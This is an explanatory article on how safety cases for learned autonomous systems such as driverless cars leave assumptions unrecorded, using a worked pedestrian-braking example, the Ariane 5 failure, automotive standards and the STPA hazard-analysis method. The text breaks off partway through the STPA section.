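# Undocumented assumptions in the safety analysis of learned autonomous systems, and the methods that find them

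## What a safety case is and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Such an argument is needed before a driverless car, a drone or a warehouse robot operates among people. The practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and has since spread to railways, aerospace and defence.

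Every safety case holds only under certain conditions. For an autonomous vehicle, for example, the tyres must grip, the sensors must be clean, and the software on the road must be the software that was tested. An undocumented assumption is a condition that must hold for a safety claim to be true but that the safety analysis does not record. These assumptions are a particular concern in systems with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a written specification.

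Regulators have started to rely on safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules take a safety-case approach. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports that accompany UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Manufacturers still have to test, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) mentions simulation, track testing and trials on real roads. But with fewer fixed tests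 to fail, there are fewer chances to discover a gap in the written argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian". Evidence is factual material such as test results, calculations and field records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims.

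Definitions of a safety case vary slightly. The entry in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* requires a compelling case that a system is "safe". BSI's *safety case* (2023), the British standards body's entry for automated vehicles, requires "acceptably safe", which is more realistic. Both tie the claim to a particular application in a particular operating environment, which introduces many assumptions. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, bases confidence in a system on justified beliefs about the system and its environment, but developers design only the system.

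Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. One of the two popular notations is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines its symbols in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A circle points to a piece of evidence. A parallelogram describes the strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it. Other symbols attach to the side of a goal or strategy. A context box specifies what the claim is about, a justification explains why the author thinks a step is acceptable, and an oval marked "A" holds an assumption.

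The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning one the writer of the safety case does not argue for. A claim that relies on an assumption holds only if the assumption is true. The assumption also applies to everything below the point where the writer attaches it, so a whole branch of the diagram can depend on one oval near the top. In the standard's own example, the strategy is to argue that developers have eliminated all hazards, and the oval beside it reads "All credible hazards have been identified". This is a large assumption, but because it is written down, a reviewer can ask what supports it.

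In the other notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, an assumption is a claim that the author asserts as true without justification, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems. Their templates also use side claims, which justify the step from smaller claims to a bigger one. For example, a developer might support a claim about all pedestrians with one sub-claim about adults and another about children. The side claim is that these two groups cover everyone, including wheelchair users. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side claims for conciseness, but that a real application would need them. Omitting a side claim is easy, but it leaves unstated the premise that makes the step valid.

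Context boxes cause a subtler problem because they can hide assumptions. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) found that readers could take a GSN context box reading "Control System Definition" as a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, as a label for the system under discussion, or as a pointer to a document. Only the claim can be false, and only a reader who takes the box as a claim will think to check it. Graydon also reproduces a mistake that the GSN standard warns against, in which an author records "System has no common mode failures" as context. This is a large assumption, since it rules out any single cause disabling several parts at once, but readers expect a context box to contain background.

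Evidence also rests on assumptions. For example, a braking test on a dry track supports a claim about wet streets only if we assume that the two are alike. Kelly (2011), who wrote one of the first specifications of GSN, therefore asks developers to state and justify the assumptions and implicit judgements in their evidence.

### Losses, hazards and operating conditions

Safety analysis aims to prevent losses, which are outcomes that those affected find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury or a wrecked vehicle. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. In his chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, John Thomas explains the difference with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. Engineers cannot control the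 wind, so they work on the release, which is the hazard.

One of Thomas's hazards for a vehicle is failing to keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles. Brake failure is a possible cause of this hazard rather than a hazard itself. Many engineers would list it first, but an analysis that starts there tends to focus on broken parts. A car with working brakes can still hit someone because the road is icy or because the brakes never received a command. The car industry has separate standards for the two situations. As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but are still dangerous, for instance because they perceive their surroundings poorly.

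Developers use an operational design domain (ODD) to describe the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, time of day and traffic. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive ODD, which includes only what it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything except the listed exclusions. The choice matters most for conditions the developers forgot. If no one thought about ice, a restrictive ODD leaves icy roads outside the safety claim, though the car may still drive onto one. A permissive ODD includes icy roads, so the safety claim covers them even though no one considered ice.

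Skoglund and colleagues chose the restrictive form for their own machine-readable format, but their templates have default values, and engineers have to fill in only the entries that lack one. The direction of travel has no default, so someone must choose left or right. The lane width is 2.7 metres unless someone changes it. A default that no one revisits is a recorded assumption that no one on the project chose.

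Developers who specify an ODD carefully may make it very narrow. Borg and colleagues wrote a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Its ODD is a single-lane rural asphalt road in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even for this ODD, the assurance process they followed calls for 34 separate items of evidence.

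SMIRK's learned component is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Its developers set numerical targets and data requirements instead of specifying what a pedestrian looks like. One target was that the network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The simulator's catalogue of human figures limited the data, because all its road workers were men and all its children were boys. The paper records this limitation, and also that the system is not designed to recognise people sitting or lying on the road.

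### Written down, known to someone, or unnoticed

SMIRK's limits are documented assumptions, so a reviewer can dispute them and an operator can check them. They can still be false on a real road, where a pedestrian may be lying down or a child may be a girl.

Some engineers know of other conditions but do not record them in the safety case. A brake specialist knows that any stopping distance assumes a certain grip, and would say so if asked, but the safety case contains only the distance. A borderline example comes from AI companies' policies for managing the dangers of their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of those policies, gives one company half marks on this point because the company acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but referred to other work instead of spelling them out.

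Other conditions have gone unnoticed. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, ISO 21448 accounts for them by separating tests against known hazardous scenarios from a search for unknown ones. Scenarios found in the search are added to the known list.

Some undocumented assumptions are known to a few engineers, while others have occurred to no one. An analyst can find the first kind through interviews, for example by asking the brake specialist the right question about grip. Finding the second kind requires a procedure that generates the questions. Which kind an assumption is depends on who is consulted, since a fact about tyres can be common knowledge in one department and unknown to the person who writes the safety case.

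Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, holds that most accidents result from planned or unplanned changes in the assumptions that the design's safety depended on. She offers this as an observation rather than a statistic, and the accidents she discusses happened mostly at chemical plants, refineries and oil rigs. Her observation is still a good reason to list the assumptions.

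### A car that brakes for pedestrians

The car in the following example is invented, and its figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The example provides a single system to which the different methods of analysis can be applied.

The car drives through a town at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It has a human driver, a radar, a braking controller, and a camera whose images go to a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. If either the network or the radar reports a person in the car's path, the controller brakes as hard as it can. If the readings are too uncertain for automatic braking, the car sounds a warning and leaves the braking to the driver. The ODD specifies only paved town streets and a top speed of 15 m/s.

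Detection happens at a range of 35 metres. From detection until the brakes take hold, 0.5 seconds pass. The total stopping distance is then

*d = vt + v² / (2μg)*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. With *μ* = 0.7, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, the car covers 7.5 metres during the delay and 16.4 metres under braking, 23.9 metres in all. It stops with 11 metres to spare, and the engineers claim in the safety case that it stops in time.

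With *μ* = 0.3, roughly the value for packed snow, the braking distance grows to 38.2 metres and the total stopping distance to 45.7 metres. The car reaches the pedestrian at about 8 m/s, close to 30 km/h, even though every part is working.

The claim depends on five conditions that the safety case does not mention:

- A: the road has enough grip.
- B: pedestrians look and cross as they did in the training data.
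- C: the camera and the radar miss pedestrians independently of each other.
- D: the driver watches the road and reacts to a warning.
- E: the detector and the camera are unchanged since testing.

A brake specialist would name A at once, but the team may not have thought of C. A reader can't tell whether anyone did, because the file lists none of the five assumptions.

Assumption A enters through *μ*. The value 0.7 was right on the day of the brake test, but the claim covers every paved street in town. A similar gap contributed to an aircraft accident that Thomas describes in his lectures. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 had software that kept the thrust reversers shut until the sensors detected that the plane was on the ground, which required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The plane touched down in a crosswind,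 one side first, on a wet runway where the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. The software operated as designed, but the reversers did not open until nine seconds after touchdown, the pilots could not override the software, and the plane ran off the runway and caught fire.

Assumption B concerns the 35-metre detection range, which comes from tests with people who resemble those in the training images. The system may not detect someone under a large umbrella, or someone stepping backwards off the kerb, until the car is much closer. SMIRK's developers listed the kinds of people in their data, so a reader can see who is missing, but this safety case gives only the range.

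Assumption C matters because the radar serves as a backup for the camera. If the two miss pedestrians independently, the chance that both miss the same person is the product of their separate miss rates, which is very small. That calculation doesn't hold when a parked van hides a child from both sensors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure. SMIRK's second sensor provides no such backup, because its network examines only objects that the radar has already found. If either the radar or the network misses a pedestrian, SMIRK does not brake.

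Assumption D is that the driver will do their job. SMIRK's hazard analysis records a similar assumption. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, "since the driver can brake". A driver looking at a phone can brake, but may not see the pedestrian in time.

Assumption E concerns time. The test results apply to one version of the network and one camera setup, and a software update, a new windscreen or a knock to the camera mount can leave the car with a detector that no one has tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a safety case record how the system can change over the period the claim covers. Without such a record, a context box that reads "pedestrian detector, version 3" has the ambiguity Graydon describes, because it could be a label or a claim that the car is running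 version 3 today.

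## Why assumptions about learned systems go unwritten

One reason that assumptions go unrecorded is that engineers use training data in place of a specification. Engineers who write a pedestrian detector by hand have to specify what counts as a pedestrian. The braking car's engineers collected images instead, so no one had to decide how the detector should treat pedestrians with umbrellas. Another reason is that engineers describe operating limits in everyday words, which may not match what the network responds to. Other causes are older than machine learning: reused parts, gaps between companies, trust in simulators, and changes after approval.

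### Data in place of a specification

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that with machine learning, no one defines the system's objectives directly. The operating conditions are then whatever the dataset happens to contain, and the main evidence of safety is an error rate.

An error rate is an average. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a formula for it while analysing a network that spots no-entry signs for taxiing aircraft. In slightly simplified notation, it is

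*P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)*

where the sum runs over all possible inputs *x*, *P(x)* is how often each input occurs, and *e(x)* is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The result depends on the inputs as much as on the network. A test estimates it using the frequencies in the test set, where an absent condition has a frequency of zero. That condition adds nothing to the measured error rate, however badly the network handles it.

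Suppose the braking car's network misses 2% of the pedestrians in its test set, none of whom carries a large umbrella, but would miss 60% of pedestrians who carry one. If 1% of pedestrians in town carry one, the true miss rate there is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 2.6%. On a wet day, when 30% carry one, it is 19.4%. The test result would be 2% in both cases, and it would still be 2% if the network missed every pedestrian with a large umbrella.

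Taking many pictures of the same person helps less than it seems to. If the errors were independent, a network that misses 5% of images would miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 times. But Pai notes that a trained network that no longer learns always produces the same output for the same input. Consecutive images of one umbrella are nearly identical, so the network is likely to repeat its error.

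Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, gives the example of a network that detects road signs for a car on British roads. The data are about 52,000 images from Germany. Hawkins describes checks that the cameras are comparable, that no irrelevant German signs remain, that the labels are accurate, that the types of sign are balanced, and that the images cover enough kinds of weather and lighting. None of these checks addresses the fact that Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so many signs will appear on the opposite side of the picture. The network may cope with this, but the safety argument depends on its doing so. Hawkins is a specialist in safety cases and wrote the example to demonstrate good practice.

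Data from human drivers can also omit hazards that the drivers habitually avoid. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) collected sound and faulty safety arguments they had encountered, mostly for autonomous ground vehicles. One of their hypothetical cases is an emergency braking system that works poorly in tight bends. If human drivers habitually slow down there, the crash records may show no problem, and an autonomous car that takes the bends faster will be the first to encounter it. Koopman and colleagues call this effect the human filter.

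### Limits in the wrong vocabulary

People write an ODD in terms that matter to people, such as rain, fog and city streets. A network can have limits that these terms don't capture. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a light haze that makes perception fail, though a human driver would hardly notice it.

Even when developers test for a condition, they have to translate the result into the terms of the requirement. Hawkins's robustness requirement lists four levels of fog: none, low, medium and high. The test added increasing amounts of artificial haze to images, and the network reached its target score up to a haze level of 0.5. To claim that the car can read signs in medium fog, developers must therefore also assume that medium fog corresponds to no more than 0.5 on the haze scale, and that the network responds to artificial haze as it does to real fog.

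Limits can also depend on several conditions at once. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies a self-parking car. Its first ODD sorts each condition into bands, such as "high" vehicle lighting (50 to 150 lux) and "medium" speed (31 to 60 km/h). Limits derived from simulated runs instead fell in the middle of these bands, at about 60 lux and about 44 km/h, and the angle of the sun determined which of the two applied. Some of the published rules contradict each other at higher speeds, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But an ODD that gives a separate range for each condition cannot express a speed limit that applies only at certain sun angles.

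### Reused parts and missing drivers

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch and kept running after lift-off so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had no use for this, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

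During the flight, the function tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer. The number was too large, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and stopped at almost the same moment.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, according to a summary of the findings hosted by Universität Bielefeld. Project partners at several levels had agreed to the decision, so people knew of the assumption. However, the Inquiry Board found no reference to a justification in the source code and concluded that the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured"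 the assumption from outside reviewers.

Standards can also carry old assumptions. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is the chance that someone, usually the driver, can prevent harm after a malfunction. The standard generally allows less stringent requirements for a part if a competent driver could cope with its malfunction. Helen Monkhouse, a car-safety engineer, writes in the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) that automotive safety practice is built on the driver being in control and responsible for safety.

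Koopman and colleagues list some of the things engineers have counted on drivers to do: press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, keep the car under control when a tyre bursts, and bring the car to a stop after debris smashes the windscreen. A fully autonomous car has to do all of this itself, or the original ratings no longer hold. Those ratings may still be in the file, and may be correct for the car as it was first sold.

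### What companies do not tell each other

A company that fits self-driving equipment to another manufacturer's vehicle may have no access to the vehicle's safety analysis. It would then have to guess which failures the driver was supposed to handle. Koopman and colleagues advise such companies to obtain or reverse-engineer these assumptions, and to plan for defects that have occurred in comparable production cars. One such defect is a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel.

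The specification for Ariane 5's inertial system omitted information that the partners and the supplier needed from each other. The partners agreed to leave out the new rocket's trajectory, and the supplier built what the specification described. The specification also did not state the operating limits that followed from the way the unit was built. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought a statement of such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, because it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

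A supplier can state the largest number a piece of code will accept. An equivalent statement for the braking car's pedestrian detector would have to cover the people, clothing, weather and camera positions in the training images, and it would still describe the data rather than the network's limits.

### Trust in the simulator

Before the launch, engineers simulated complete Ariane 5 flights many times. They used much of the real equipment but replaced the two inertial units with software models. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for leaving them out, but saw a definite risk in assuming that the units' qualification tests, or their use on Ariane 4, had validated them. Feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault.

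Developers of learned systems often simulate the inputs too. In Hawkins's example, the dataset has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare. Reviewers check a random sample to confirm that the images are relevant and accurate. This establishes that the rain looks right to a person, but not that the network reacts to it as it would to real rain, which the safety argument needs.

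Even with a perfect simulator, developers would still have to choose what to simulate. Koopman and colleagues point out that if developers fix bugs until a simulated test suite passes, the system is free only of the bugs that the suite can find. A faithful simulation of rain and light won't include a pedestrian under an umbrella unless someone thinks to add one.

### Changes after approval

Road testing takes a lot of driving, which makes it tempting to keep using the results after the system changes. In 2016, about one person died on US roads for every 85 million miles driven. Koopman and colleagues calculate that a single-occupant vehicle would need 255 million test miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. One death during testing would raise the figure to 403 million. They argue that developers generally cannot count any miles from before the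 last change that could affect safety.

Developers can avoid redoing a safety assessment by calling a change small. According to Koopman and colleagues, the US government's 2016 policy on automated vehicles implicitly allowed this, because it required an updated assessment only for significant changes. They object that a single bad line of code can be catastrophic. It is even harder to say what counts as a small change to a neural network. In Hawkins's example, developers train many candidate networks for the same task, and each turns out different. A retrained network is therefore a new detector, even if the developers have added only a few hundred images.

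Removing a safeguard is also a change to the system. If a mechanical interlock regularly prevents accidents but no one reports when it engages, the interlock appears unnecessary. Koopman and colleagues see aspects of this problem in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine accidents. A driverless-car company makes a similar decision when it removes the human safety driver after a long run without crashes. It assumes either that the driver's interventions made no difference or that it recorded and analysed all of them.

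A system's surroundings also change. On Halloween, for example, pedestrians in costume have unfamiliar shapes, and every car in a fleet encounters them on the same evening. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) questions the usual definition of a safety case because that definition refers to a "given" operating environment, while real environments change and no one can define them completely.

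### What the standards require

The search for unknown hazardous scenarios in the current edition of ISO 21448 (2022) can reveal conditions that developers left out of the ODD. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a companion standard, IEEE 2846-2022, formalises the assumptions that an automated vehicle's decision-making models rely on, including how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. For the braking car, one such assumption would be how suddenly a pedestrian might step off the kerb.

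UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is in its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It requires a safety case and gives developers long lists of prompts, or topics to consider. It covers infrastructure, services and support processes as well as the vehicle, if safety depends on them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the prompts encourage developers to think about exceptional conditions in the ODD, but that the standard leaves those writing a safety case some latitude in defining "safe".

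Under UL 4600, developers may not silently assume an orderly environment, according to wording that GlobalSpec reproduces. The example is a fire where a crowd has spilled into the street among hoses and falling debris, and injured people are calling for driverless cars to take them to hospital. If the vehicle cannot operate safely there, developers must state this in the safety case, and leaving it out counts as a claim that the vehicle can.

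ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles. Hawkins restates its main requirements. Developers must define the space of inputs that the AI system will receive. They must trace each refined safety requirement to a higher-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. If the system meets a requirement in only part of the input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. They must also analyse the dataset for gaps that could affect safety, and assess any differences between the environments in which the system is developed and run.

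These requirements would help with the braking car. An analysis of the dataset might well find the missing umbrellas (assumption B), and a UL 4600 prompt might lead the team to consider ice (assumption A). Assumption D, the attentive driver, is harder to address because UL 4600 places drivers' vigilance and responsibilities outside its scope, while ISO 26262's controllability rating assumes a competent driver. A team could consult both standards and still have no evidence that its drivers watch the road.

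A standard cannot make developers record an assumption they haven't noticed. Koopman and colleagues warn that some unnoticed assumptions survive even a thorough engineering review. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, and its lists of prompts as incomplete.

### How much of this is new

Ariane 5 had no learned component, and its engineers still lost track of a crucial assumption. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software failures in general are systematic, meaning that they come from the design rather than from random breakdowns like those of a worn part. Khlaaf holds that machine-learning models share this difficulty and add to it. McDermid and colleagues likewise argue that established safety principles still hold for autonomous systems, although the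 methods need additions.

Some of the difficulty comes from driving on streets and would exist even without learning. McDermid and colleagues mention the Docklands Light Railway in London, one of several driverless systems with good safety records. Barriers keep people off its tracks, and signals control the traffic. A hand-written program for driving through a town would need many more assumptions than one for running a train.

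Khlaaf also calls machine-learning models non-deterministic, which is not true of every model. A network that stops learning before release, like the braking car's, is deterministic in Pai's sense. Its errors may look random because no two camera images are identical, but the same conditions tend to produce them again.

Learning makes the assumptions harder to find. The Ariane engineers could list every risky conversion in the code, and there were seven. Anyone who saw that list could have asked why three had no protection, and could have compared the expected values with the new rocket's trajectory. Engineers can't get such a list from a neural network. Hawkins's sign detector for a car starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck, because the two vehicles were judged to encounter sufficiently similar scenes. A truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's. If the network depends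 on that height, the dependence is spread across its numerical weights and doesn't appear in any line of code. Further training on images from a car may remove the dependence, but the engineers would have to suspect it before they could design a test for it.

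## STPA: looking for unsafe commands and their causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that starts from commands rather than parts. The analyst models who or what controls the system, identifies the situations in which each command would be dangerous, and works out what could cause a controller to make a mistake. The main guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions among the causes of accidents that the method can help engineers anticipate.

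### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly divide a system into components, consider how each could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if components behave the same way in the system as they do alone, and don't affect one another through feedback or other indirect routes. These assumptions were close enough to true for electromechanical machinery, but in systems with a lot of software, components can cause an accident together even though each meets its requirements.

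One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut down the engines on touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software began reading the sensors early, to even out the load on the processor, and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

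A less serious example comes from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked, but it relied on the assumption that only a thief would move a car without starting it.

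The accident model behind STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to the thing it controls and receives feedback about it. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. A broken part can make it inadequate, but so can a wrong process model, even when nothing is broken. For example, the lander's software had a process model that wrongly placed the spacecraft on the ground.

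In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for a robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. They used STPA with another method and found that many hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misreading the robot's state, not from component failures.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

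STPA has four steps. In the first, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the car that brakes for pedestrians, the loss is that someone is killed or injured. Two hazards are enough for the example:

- H1: the car does not keep a safe distance from pedestrians.
- H2: the car does not keep a safe distance from other vehicles.

H2 matters because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The team then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians". Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, without naming components such as the brakes in any of them.

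The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The diagram for the braking car would contain the elements below. It adds sensors that send wheel speed to the braking controller, which were not in the earlier description.

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Software updates, instructions to drivers | Reports of faults and crashes |
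| Driver | Pressure on the brake pedal | View of the road, warning sound |
| Braking controller | "Brake" | Detections from the network and the radar, wheel speed |

An arrow in the diagram means only that a route for the command or feedback exists, not that the driver hears the warning or obeys the instructions. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. The braking controller has this flaw because it gets no information about how slippery the road is. An engineer who notices this can already identify assumption A, that the road has enough grip.

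### When "brake" is the wrong command

In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas say that this list is provably complete, although the contexts are still for the analyst to find. For the command "brake", the table might look like this:

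| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | U1: The controller does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path. | H1 |
| Given wrongly | U2: The controller commands full braking when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind. | H2 |
| Too late | U3: The controller commands braking more than 0.7 seconds later than designed when a pedestrian is in the car's path. | H1 |
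| Stopped too soon | U4: The controller releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian. | H1 |

The timing and duration rows could have more entries. Braking too early could also surprise the driver behind, and a car that keeps braking after the pedestrian has gone may end up stopped in traffic.

Each entry describes the actual state of the world, not the controller's model of it. "The controller does not brake because its model shows a clear road" would be a mistake because it mixes the unsafe command with one of its causes, which could distract the analyst from the other causes.

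The figure in U3 comes from the stopping distance. On dry asphalt the car stops with about 11 metres to spare, and at 15 m/s it covers that distance in 0.7 seconds. The *STPA Handbook* leaves such figures "TBD" (to be determined) in its aircraft examples. To calculate this one, the team has to choose a value for the road's grip. On packed snow, even a prompt command comes too late. A team that calculates the figure for more than one surface will find assumption A at this step.

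U1 stays in the table even if the driver can brake. Leveson and Thomas don't accept a safeguard as a reason to delete an entry, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may fail. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, relied on the driver when they rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable. Under the STPA rule, the entry would have stayed in the table, and someone would have had to consider what the driver was doing.

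### From the command back to its causes

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The controller may have failed physically, its decision rules may be wrong, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match reality. If the process model is wrong, the analyst has to find out why. The feedback may have been false, late or missing, the controller may have misinterpreted it, or the design may never have provided any.

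In U1, the controller does not brake for a pedestrian, probably because its process model shows a clear road. The model shows a clear road because neither the network nor the radar has detected anyone. The analyst has to find out why, because a designer can't tell what to fix from "no detection" alone. In one of their examples, Leveson and Thomas stop at a missing touchdown signal and add the note "Why? This scenario needs to be finished." For U1, a finished scenario might be that a child walks out from behind a parked van, which blocks the view of both the camera and the radar until the child is 10 metres away.

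U4, in which the controller releases the brakes too soon, can occur even when the sensors work correctly. Suppose the controller releases the brakes once the wheel-speed sensors read zero. On ice, the wheels may lock while the car continues to slide. The sensors correctly read zero, but the controller's process model then represents the car as stationary, so the controller releases the brakes. The *STPA Handbook* describes a similar case in an aircraft, where the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero during anti-skid braking and the automatic brakes don't engage because the controller's process model represents the plane as stopped.

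The analyst must also consider cases where the controller issues the correct command. The command may not reach the brakes, the actuator that applies them may respond slowly, or the brakes may grip the wheels while the tyres slide. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the last case with a plane that doesn't slow down on a wet runway even though its brakes work.

### Turning a scenario around

A loss scenario states how control could break down. Its negation states a condition that the design relies on:

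| Loss scenario | Condition the design relied on |
|---|---|
| A van hides a child from the camera and the radar. | Nothing hides a pedestrian from both sensors at once. |
| The wheels lock on ice and the controller releases the brakes. | If the wheels are not turning, the car is not moving. |
| The controller brakes in time but the tyres slide. | Every road has enough grip for the car to stop within 35 metres. |

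The van scenario yields a specific form of assumption C, that the sensors miss pedestrians independently, and the sliding tyres yield assumption A. The condition about the wheels came from following one cell of the table back to a sensor, and is not among assumptions A to E.

Leveson and Thomas make this connection in a chapter on warning signs. Designers create safety controls in response to the causal scenarios, so the scenarios "form the assumptions" behind the controls. Their example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. TCAS must work for two aircraft approaching each other at a combined speed of up to 1,200 knots. Its specification records the assumptions that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots and that the other aircraft won't make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape. TCAS is older than STPA, and these assumptions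 came from its design goals, its expected environment and an earlier hazard analysis. The *STPA Handbook* says that STPA results could generate them too.

A new safeguard can introduce a new assumption. TCAS instructions could distract pilots during take-off, so the designers let pilots switch them off. This is safe only if pilots use the switch at the intended times, an assumption the specification also records. Similarly, the braking car's warning sound makes the car depend on assumption D, that the driver is attentive.

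The team still has to write down the negated sentence. Engineers who read the ice scenario may go straight to a remedy, such as a second way of measuring speed, without recording what the original design assumed. In their guidance on warning signs, Leveson and Thomas advise recording the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false.

### How far the prompts lead to A to E

The *STPA Handbook* has long lists of possible causes to help analysts write scenarios. These lists cover three of the braking car's five assumptions quite directly.

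Assumption A, that there is enough grip, falls under disturbances from the environment, which include a wet runway. Assumption D, that the driver watches the road and reacts, falls under human controllers. The lists mention distraction, lower alertness in people who monitor something that rarely goes wrong, and overreliance on automation. Assumption E, that the detector and camera have not changed since testing, falls under sensors that change over time and software that someone alters from outside. One example is aircraft software that the manufacturer updates over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff.

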